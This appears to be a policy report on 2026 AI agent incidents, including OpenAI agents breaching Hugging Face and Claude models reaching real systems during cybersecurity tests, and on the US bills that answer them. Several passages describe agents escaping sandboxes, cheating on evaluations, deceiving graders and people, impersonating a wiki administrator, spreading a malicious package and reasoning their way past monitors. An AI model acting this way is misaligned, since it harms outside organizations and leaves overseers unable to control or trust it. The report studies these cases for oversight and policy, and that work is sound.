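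Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, testified about scheming. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) defines scheming as models knowingly deceiving humans to pursue their own goals while concealing their true capabilities and intentions. Hobbhahn wrote that such concerns were no longer just thought experiments. It is doubtful that the Hugging Face agents fit his definition, because they were mostly deceiving software and were trying to pass a test that people had given them.

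Hobbhahn argued that capabilities were outpacing alignment, citing a task in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures are good evidence of growing skill, but Hobbhahn had no equivalent figure for alignment, and there is no agreed way to produce one.

Hobbhahn also warned that researchers were losing the ability to follow how models reason. When Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was only partly in English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said another model could try to translate such reasoning, but called that a "very brittle solution".

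METR had been more optimistic in the spring. It found that the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Both accounts fit the Hugging Face case, in which the investigators understood enough of the agents' reasoning to describe their motives but were unsure what some passages meant.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, argued that alignment tests were losing their value. He said in his spoken statement that this was because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, their reasoning is getting harder to read, and they are becoming skilled enough at hacking to cover up misbehavior (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He added that the models in the July incident had apparently received some alignment training and had reasonable-looking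 scores on alignment tests.

Kokotajlo concluded that behavior in tests would "soon provide almost no evidence" about behavior in new situations. That is probably too strong, since failing a test still reveals a problem, even if passing reveals little. He also complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several swarms, and compared this to visiting Jurassic Park to look into a worker's death without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

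Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry", though not necessarily inventing new attacks on such systems. He also said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks well.

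The Monterrey attack was a case of misuse, because the AI was doing what its user wanted. It is relevant to misalignment only because a misaligned agent could exploit the same weaknesses. It also shows that a basic precaution can still defeat an AI-assisted attack.

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that many criminal statutes depend on proving what a person intended. OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to hack test targets, not Hugging Face, and a prosecutor cannot charge an agent. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm called the breach a "concrete example" of how agents expose gaps in the law. He favored rules that would hold developers responsible for the most serious harms without proof of intent. Courts applying such a rule would not need to decide what the agents were trying to do, though engineers would still need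 to know in order to prevent another incident.

Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody knew how many such incidents had occurred, because companies may never report many of them. Hawley said he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about the rise in cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's account of its own cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The company then found a fourth case, from January. It widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation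 without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the systems it attacked were part of the simulation. By September, the company had changed its view and identified two kinds of misalignment: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", in which it keeps trying to finish a task even when that could do harm.

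Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by restarting the models from points in the original records and changing the evidence they were given. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems had installed it. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

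Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model had stopped as soon as it realized its target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

Anthropic admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The same caution applies to the Hugging Face report, which bases its account of the agents' motives largely on their written reasoning. A model that can persuade itself that the internet is fake might also misdescribe its motives. Actions are firmer evidence, and in the Hugging Face case they fit the stated motive, since most of the board's activity before the attack concerned ways to cheat on the test.

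The assessment also supports Kokotajlo's warning about tests. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the exercise that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show how they would behave in a real one. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the original Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

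Anthropic found no attempt in these cases to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic has a stake in that finding, but it released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyze and agreed to let METR investigate. The agreement gives METR access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

### Misaligned goals, a passing score, or poor security

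People have explained these incidents in three ways. Some think the models have picked up goals of their own, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Others think the models were trying too hard to pass a test. Still others mainly blame companies that built insecure test environments and monitored them badly.

A model that will do anything for a passing score is also misaligned, because its developers wanted it to solve the task honestly. The cleaning robot that covers its lens is misaligned in the same way. The dispute is therefore about how far the unintended goals extend, which matters for predicting what a more capable model would do.

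If models had goals that lasted beyond their tasks, they would likely misbehave even on easy tasks, gather access or money that the task does not require, and hide from the people who could stop them. Neither METR's review in the spring nor Anthropic's assessment found clear evidence of such behavior in real work. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks and impersonated one of its administrators. In a British government test, an agent created false human identities to manipulate people. These cases are worrying because the agents deceived people, not just a scorer, but at least the wiki agents seem to have been working on their assigned tasks.

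If models are trying to get a high score, they should misbehave mostly when a task is hard or impossible, direct their deception at whatever grades them, and stop when they have nothing left to gain. The Hugging Face incident fits this pattern well, with one important exception. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that might help other agents. Some had little chance of passing anyway, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. The agents seem to have adopted the broader aim of helping the group cheat, which their developers had not given them either.

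If poor security was the main cause, incidents should occur where test environments have security holes and stop when companies close them. Anthropic believes its cases would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. Reports that OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak monitoring also support this explanation. Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and the word can draw attention away from the people who set up the test.

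Security gaps alone do not explain why agents exceed their limits. Models also behave differently in the same environment, as Anthropic's simulations showed. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found 19 actions outside the permitted limits in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35 runs. Most of the 19 came from one agent's long sequence of activity, so they are weak evidence for ranking the models precisely. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

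A strong drive to complete tasks, combined with poor security, best explains the evidence so far. This is less alarming than a plan to seize power, but an agent can do great damage without one. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited capability is the main protection, the risk will grow as models improve, even if their goals stay the same.

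### Observations that would decide between the explanations

Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing one condition at a time and recording what agents attempt, including attempts that fail.

| Change | If models have lasting goals of their own | If models are chasing a score | If poor security is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace impossible tasks with easy ones | Some agents still break the rules | Violations become rare | Violations continue wherever there is a hole |
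| Tell agents that their score is final | Some continue | Most stop | Little changes |
| Close every known hole | Attempts continue, even on easy tasks | Attempts continue on hard tasks | Attempts largely stop |
| Put different models in the same insecure test | Rates vary with the models' goals | Rates vary with how training rewarded passing | Rates are similar |

Anthropic has run part of the last comparison, and the large difference between its models is evidence against the view that security alone explains the behavior. The other tests have the problem Kokotajlo described, that a model may behave differently when it recognizes an experiment. Records of real work inside the companies would be more reliable if investigators could see ordinary days as well as the incidents.

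Training records could also help. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether a developer's planned fix addresses the cause. A steady rise in violations as training rewarded models for passing tests would support the score explanation. In an early result, Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but the behavior did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

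OpenAI's records of the agents that entered its own systems after July 13 may be the most useful evidence. If those agents were still trying to pass the evaluation, the incident was probably a larger version of the cheating that METR had already catalogued. If they kept extending their access after they stopped trying to pass it, that would be the first strong evidence outside a laboratory scenario of the goals that Bengio warned about in 2023.

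## Proposals compared: licensing, testing, incident reports and liability

Independent investigators learned what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face because OpenAI gave them access for six days. Most of the AI safety bills before Congress in late 2026 would replace such voluntary access with legal duties. The bills differ on what a developer must do, when, and who can act if it refuses.

When a rule takes effect matters for alignment. According to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026), OpenAI was still testing a new model when its agents broke out, so a rule that takes effect at a product's release would have come too late.

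### Seven kinds of rule

| Rule | What a developer must do | When | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Get permission for certain models | Before building or releasing them | A regulator, which can revoke the license |
| Government testing | Give officials a model to test | Usually before release | A federal department |
| Mandatory access for outside evaluators | Let independent experts examine models and records | During development and internal use | A regulator, acting on the evaluators' reports |
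| Incident reports | Tell the government about dangerous failures | Within hours or days | Usually the Commerce Department |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm | Always | A regulator or a court |
| Liability | Pay for damage | After the harm | A court, when someone sues |
| Limits on computing power for AI research | Use less of it to automate research | Always | Not yet specified |

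These duties fall mainly on frontier developers, though liability can also reach the people and businesses that use a model.

Licensing would give the government the most control. Sam Altman asked for it in 2023, but none of the main proposals of 2026 would introduce it outright. A licensing office needs to know what a safe model looks like before it can approve one, and Stuart Russell admitted to senators that nobody knew how to write a rule defining one. One response is to collect test results first and decide about licenses afterward, as Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in the bill they introduced on September 29, 2025.

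### Testing at the Energy Department

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up a testing program. The program would cover any system whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior). A developer that refused could not release the system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

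Teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to break each model's safeguards. The department would also arrange blind evaluations and, where feasible, classified assessments by outsiders. The aim is to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss of control and scheming. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks.

The bill would bar the release of a model if the company refused to participate in testing, but a company that participated could release its model even if the results were very poor. The results would be used to write a plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days, that must recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress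 renewed it.

The threshold is out of date. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The bill would therefore not cover most of that year's models from one of the two leading developers. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The sponsors could fix this before a vote by basing the definition on what models can do, as Altman suggested in 2023.

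A testing program also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, must evaluate models before release. The center could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the center missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the strength of such a requirement depends on the center's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. Hawley and Blumenthal's program has the same weakness, since their bill does not make a developer wait for the results. Its defenders can reply that even late results would serve the program's stated purpose of giving Congress evidence it lacks.

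### Warner's safety board and Cruz's objection

Mark Warner's proposals became much stricter within about ten weeks. A summary from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), dated July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, described a bill that would make testing compulsory but leave incident reporting voluntary. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, developers would have had to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. Developers would not have needed the agency's approval or had to fix the problems it found. A White House executive order already offered a voluntary version of this, with access up to 30 days before release.

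The bill that Warner took to the Senate floor on September 29 would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible", Roll Call reported. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but Ted Cruz objected.

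Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. The board would write the standards and see every frontier model weeks before the public did. It would also be part of the Commerce Department, whose head answers to the president. An administration could keep finding fault with the safety plan of a company it disliked, or overlook real problems at a company it liked. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" instead.

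One answer to Cruz's objection is that companies can already challenge federal agencies' decisions in court, so the board's decision would not necessarily be final. Judges also cannot test models themselves, so to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, they need evidence that someone with access has already gathered. Congress could let the board test models but require it to get a court's approval before blocking one. That would meet much of Cruz's objection, and it resembles what he was discussing with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

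### The talks on a duty of care

Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were discussing terms that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in auditors. The negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Companies could challenge a block in court. The same part of the measure would stop states from enforcing their laws on certain AI risks.

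A duty of care goes out of date more slowly than a list of required tests, because what counts as reasonable changes with the technology. But a developer can't be sure in advance what the law requires. Rozen could not determine what would qualify as "reasonable" under the draft.

Courts often compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' systems during hacking tests in 2026, so a court making this comparison might find OpenAI no more careless than its main rival. But judges do not have to accept an industry's habits as good enough, and published federal standards would give them a better benchmark.

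### The Senate Commerce Democrats' framework

On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would have to address loss of human control and agents that escape secure tests. Her framework has six principles but no bill text.

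The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) adds that developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards. This is closer to a license than anything in the other main proposals, although an auditor would do the checking. The government and outside groups would also test models continuously.

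In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that testing whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon might need national security experts, while outside evaluators might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators and escape. Much of the alignment testing would then go to organizations like METR and Apollo Research.

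The aide said enforcement of the framework would be settled in discussions, and that penalties could be civil or criminal depending on the violation. Earlier in the year, Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had co-sponsored a bill that called only for voluntary testing standards.

NIST would have trouble writing a standard for alignment because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. It could write standards for keeping records, monitoring agents and isolating tests from the internet, all of which an auditor can check. Those standards would address some of the weaknesses that contributed to the incidents of 2026, but meeting them would not show that a model's goals were sound.

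Others object to what the framework leaves to the states. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Cantwell could offer preemption in return for Republican votes, and a strict federal standard would give states less reason to resist. But the offer makes sense only once the federal rules exist, because a state that gave up its own law while NIST was still drafting would have nothing in its place.

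### How quickly companies would have to report

Bills with otherwise similar reporting rules give companies very different deadlines. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a seven-day deadline in his AI Incident Reporting Act. For the most serious incidents, the Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Companies might not have to start reporting for some time, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) gives the commerce secretary up to 180 days to decide which models it covers.

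The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. An earlier proposal allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. New York's RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, while the deadlines in California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice depend on the severity of the incident, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains.

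The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use. The civil penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill would create a public registry of frontier developers and let state attorneys general sign up to receive the incident reports. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry had complained about an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier version and about the data developers would have to share.

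Deciding what counts as an incident is harder than choosing a reporting deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. Too narrow a definition would let companies keep quiet about near misses, while too broad a definition would send the Commerce Department thousands of reports about minor errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong file.

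The FRONTIER Act partly solves this by defining an incident through four triggers, three of which do not require harm. An agent that escaped a test but damaged nothing might count as an incident.

Events in July also support incident reporting, because they show that a report can help other companies even when it comes too late to help the victim. Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and it found break-ins that it had missed. If OpenAI had reported the breach earlier, Anthropic might have searched earlier.

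### Who should pay

On September 29 Hawley announced that he would introduce a bill making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. At the *Rogue AI* hearing the next day, he gave the examples of an agent crashing a hospital emergency room or shutting down a bank, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

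The liability standard determines what the hospital would have to prove. Under Hawley's plan, it would probably have to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Under a duty of care, it would need to show only that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, which Paul Ohm recommended to the senators, it would win by showing that the agent caused the damage, however careful the developer had been.

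Ohm also told them that they did not have to start from nothing, because state laws on civil wrongs already let victims sue. He praised the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, as flexible enough for "new and complex situations". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* describes an earlier bill that Hawley wrote with Dick Durbin. It would treat AI systems as products, so that victims and attorneys general could sue over a defective design or a failure to warn. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat circulated a draft to make suing AI developers easier on the same day that Cantwell released her framework.

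Liability works badly for the disasters that worry alignment researchers most. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. If people lost control of AI permanently, there might be no court to sue in. Lawsuits also take years, and a developer racing to be first may accept the risk of losing one later.

The threat of having to pay damages is more credible for smaller harms, and the precautions it encourages, such as better monitoring, might also prevent larger ones. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argues that victims will otherwise be able to sue only small, hostile attackers with limited funds, and it notes that Congress has already imposed strict liability for some hazardous releases.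 LawAI's argument about whom victims can sue is mainly about misuse, but it is even stronger for misalignment, where there may be no human attacker.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Marius Hobbhahn recommended that Congress require AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside the company during model development and internal use. He also wanted companies to preserve agents' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, so investigators could later trace what happened.

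Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to do more than test the final version of a model shortly before release, as they often have. By then, a misaligned model could already have started a rogue deployment inside the company or tampered with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which testing the model alone won't reveal. Apollo concludes that final-version testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo would gain business if embedded evaluators were required, but its conclusion about the incident follows from the timing.

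Some companies have agreed to try this voluntarily. On November 16, Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training rewards models for subverting the company's controls, whether models subvert them in tests or internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits on its work, which should include what the team was not allowed to see.

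A company that invites evaluators can stop inviting them. A mandatory rule would prevent that, but would not by itself make the company act on the evaluators' findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Companies can also object that letting in more outsiders increases the risk of someone leaking a model's design. Confidentiality rules for licensed auditors, which Helen Toner had proposed, would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

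### Limits on computing power for AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo was more worried about what the companies would build next. He told senators there was about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate their whole research process by the end of 2028. People would then supervise like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI systems, and would depend on those systems to explain what was happening.

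Kokotajlo recommended cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development. That share is about half, according to recent estimates, and he suggested 10 percent as an example. The companies could use the rest to serve customers, lower prices and study safety. He also proposed checking whether the companies had slowed down by seeing whether their progress toward automated research started to fall behind the trend.

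No major bill contains such a limit, and one would be hard to write. The same experiment can make a model safer and more capable, so a company could relabel much of its research as safety work. A cap on the share also becomes looser as companies buy more chips. Going from 50 percent to 10 percent would cut research computing to a fifth, but if a company's total computing power doubled every year, its research computing would return to the old amount in a little over two years. A cap on the amount of research computing would last longer. Kokotajlo's test would help detect relabeling, because progress would continue on trend if the limit wasn't working.

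Chinese companies would not have to obey an American limit, so LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes using trade to secure an agreement. Slowing down also has support inside the industry. In early August, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

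None of these proposals had become law by early December. The table gives the last significant step for each.

| Proposal | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Testing at the Energy Department | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025; sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | Standards, 45-day access, incident reports | Cruz blocked it on September 29, 2026 |
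| Cruz–Thune–Klobuchar talks | Duty of care, with a role for courts | Stalled without an agreed bill in late September |
| Hawley's liability plan | Liability for reckless design or deployment | Announced September 29, 2026 |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST standards and audits before release | Six principles, published October 7, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Transparency, audits, incident reports | Introduced in the House |

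Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote on his bill would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. He said the delay frustrated him. Most legislation also needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Solender pointed out, so none of these bills could pass with only one party's support.

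Any bill that does not pass by early January will lapse. Democrats won the Senate in November, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the Commerce Committee. Her framework is the least detailed of the six proposals but may now have the best chance of shaping the next bill.

House members had also proposed a narrower bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill, from New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and New York Republican Mike Lawler, would have NIST publish standards and best practices for organizations that use AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Guidance for these customers would do little about the tests that developers run themselves.

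### The Hugging Face incident under four rules

Suppose each of the four proposals had been law on July 11, 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | Warner's bill | Duty of care | Hawley's liability plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a model still in testing? | Partly | Partly | Probably | Probably |
| Whom must OpenAI tell, and by when? | Nobody | The government, within 30 days or 72 hours | No deadline in the reported terms | Nobody |
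| Who could have stopped the test? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI; courts could block a release | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | OpenAI pays a fine, but only if it refused to take part | No compensation in the reported terms | Undecided | OpenAI, if it was reckless |

The Risk Evaluation Act covers a developer once it takes steps to begin a large training run, so the Energy Department could have asked for OpenAI's model while it was still in testing. But the act's ban on release applies only when a developer gives people access "outside the custody of the developer". OpenAI ran the test itself and did not release the agents that escaped, so it could have cooperated fully with the department and still run the same test on the same day.

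Under Warner's bill, the board would not yet have been entitled to see OpenAI's model if its release had been more than 45 days away. The board's security standards might still have applied to the test, and a rule on isolating agents from the internet would have been the most useful part of the bill in this case.

If the reporting period had started on the day of the attack, OpenAI would have faced these deadlines:

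- July 14 under a 72-hour rule, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act;
- July 18 under Moran's seven-day rule, with Congress hearing by July 20 if the Commerce Department treated the incident as one of the most serious;
- August 10 under Warner's 30-day rule.

OpenAI told the public on July 21. Warner's ordinary deadline would have changed nothing, but under his 72-hour deadline the government would have known a week sooner. The shorter deadline would have applied only if the breach was an imminent threat to national security. OpenAI would have had to make that judgment first, and it had an obvious interest in choosing the longer period.

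None of the four rules would have given an official a clear power to stop the test. The closest is a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. But the department can't order a shutdown until it knows there is a problem. The agents roamed the internet for four days, so a report at the 72-hour limit would have left at most one day to act, and a seven-day report would have come after they had finished. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have noticed much sooner, because the company says its agents had been using unapproved message boards since May.

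Hugging Face would have had its best chance of compensation under strict liability, because OpenAI admits that its models were responsible. Under Hawley's plan, the two companies could argue for years about whether OpenAI had been reckless. OpenAI had put the models in a "sandbox", a container with limited internet access, and they escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, which sounds more like bad luck than recklessness. But if OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak monitoring, as House Democrats say, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI knew of the danger and went ahead.

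The same warnings would matter under a duty of care, and so would when OpenAI first knew that its agents had escaped. Congress can investigate both without passing any of these bills. The House Democrats' August letters, which had a total of 51 signatures according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, could not compel an answer. A committee with a willing chair can subpoena the monitoring records and the executives' replies.

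Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh urged a systemic review. This would mean establishing what went wrong at OpenAI and comparing how several companies isolate and monitor their tests. If all of them relied on similar containers and left agents unwatched for days, setting a standard for every developer would make more sense than penalizing one company.

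## How the meaning of alignment changed in hearings and bills

The four rules that might have applied to the Hugging Face incident would require tests, reports, reasonable precautions or payment, which officials and courts already know how to check. None would require a developer to build an aligned model. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, did propose making alignment itself a legal requirement in June 2025, in a bill he called the AGI Safety Act. His wording differs from both what researchers mean by alignment and what later bills cover.

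### Six wordings of the problem

Researchers also use the word "alignment" inconsistently. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), it can refer to one user's wishes or to the values of society, and "control" can mean steering AI systems in general or a specific set of safeguards for AGI. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that defines alignment more narrowly. Christiano called an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants.

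The important word is "trying". An assistant is aligned but incompetent if it misreads a request and books the wrong flight. If it books the right flight only because it knows its user is watching, it is competent but misaligned. Someone who saw only the bookings would misjudge which assistant was aligned.

| Text | Central wording | What someone would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | The system is trying to do what a person wants | What the system is trying to do |
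| Russell's testimony, July 2023 | How people can "maintain power, forever" over stronger systems | That people will stay in charge of systems nobody has built |
| AGI Safety Act, as announced in June 2025 | AGI must be "aligned with human values" and obey laws that apply to humans | Which values count, and whether the system has them |
| Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | The system "pursues goals that are different from those intended", or does one of six other things | Any one of seven kinds of behavior |
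| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls | A dangerous deception outside a test designed to provoke it |
| Hawley at the *Rogue AI* hearing, September 2026 | "they're a product" | Reckless design and serious harm |

A law needs someone to hold responsible, an event that people can observe, and a standard of conduct. Christiano's definition does not mention a developer, refers to "trying" rather than an event, and does not specify how much care anyone should take.

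In his 2023 testimony, Russell described his subject as "the problem of control", which shifts attention from the system's goals to people's power over it. A misaligned model may still be under control if it runs on a computer with no network connection, and Altman and Brockman wrote in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system might not be under control. Control is easier for a legislature to regulate than alignment, because companies can build barriers and off switches without knowing a model's goals.

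### The AGI Safety Act

Krishnamoorthi announced his bill at the House hearing on competition with China. The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), contains his one-sentence description of the bill, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with "laws that apply to humans". He described AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. *You Get to Help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, pointed out that he had not yet introduced the bill.

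Krishnamoorthi's version keeps the researchers' term but changes whom the system should be aligned with. Earlier in his statement, he showed the committee an exchange in which a teenager told a therapy chatbot that he needed to get rid of his parents so that he and the AI could be together, and the chatbot replied that this sounded perfect. A rule requiring alignment with users would not have helped, because the chatbot was going along with its user. The reply would at least have violated a rule based on human values.

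But people disagree about values, and an inspector has no way to measure whether a model has them. The bill's second requirement, obeying the law, is easier to apply because courts already interpret those laws. Still, many criminal laws require proof of intent, and somebody other than the AI would have to pay the fine. Obeying the law is also a much lower standard than alignment, since a cleaning robot can cover its own lens without breaking any law.

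A bill from Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, stays closer to the researchers' question. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, according to his office, addresses the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than AI as a tool in human hands. Altman had assured senators in 2023 that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature". The bill would fund research grants and a NIST program to develop ways to monitor AI systems for goals of their own and prevent such goals.

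Sherman can keep the scientific question because his bill does not punish anyone for failing to answer it. He also wants to prevent self-awareness, which the question does not require, since the robot can pursue the wrong goal without being aware of anything. His claim that virtually nobody is working on the problem is too strong, given the work of Apollo Research, METR and the AI companies.

### Seven ways to lose control

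The Risk Evaluation Act contains the most detailed translation. In the U.S. Senate text, a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without authorization;
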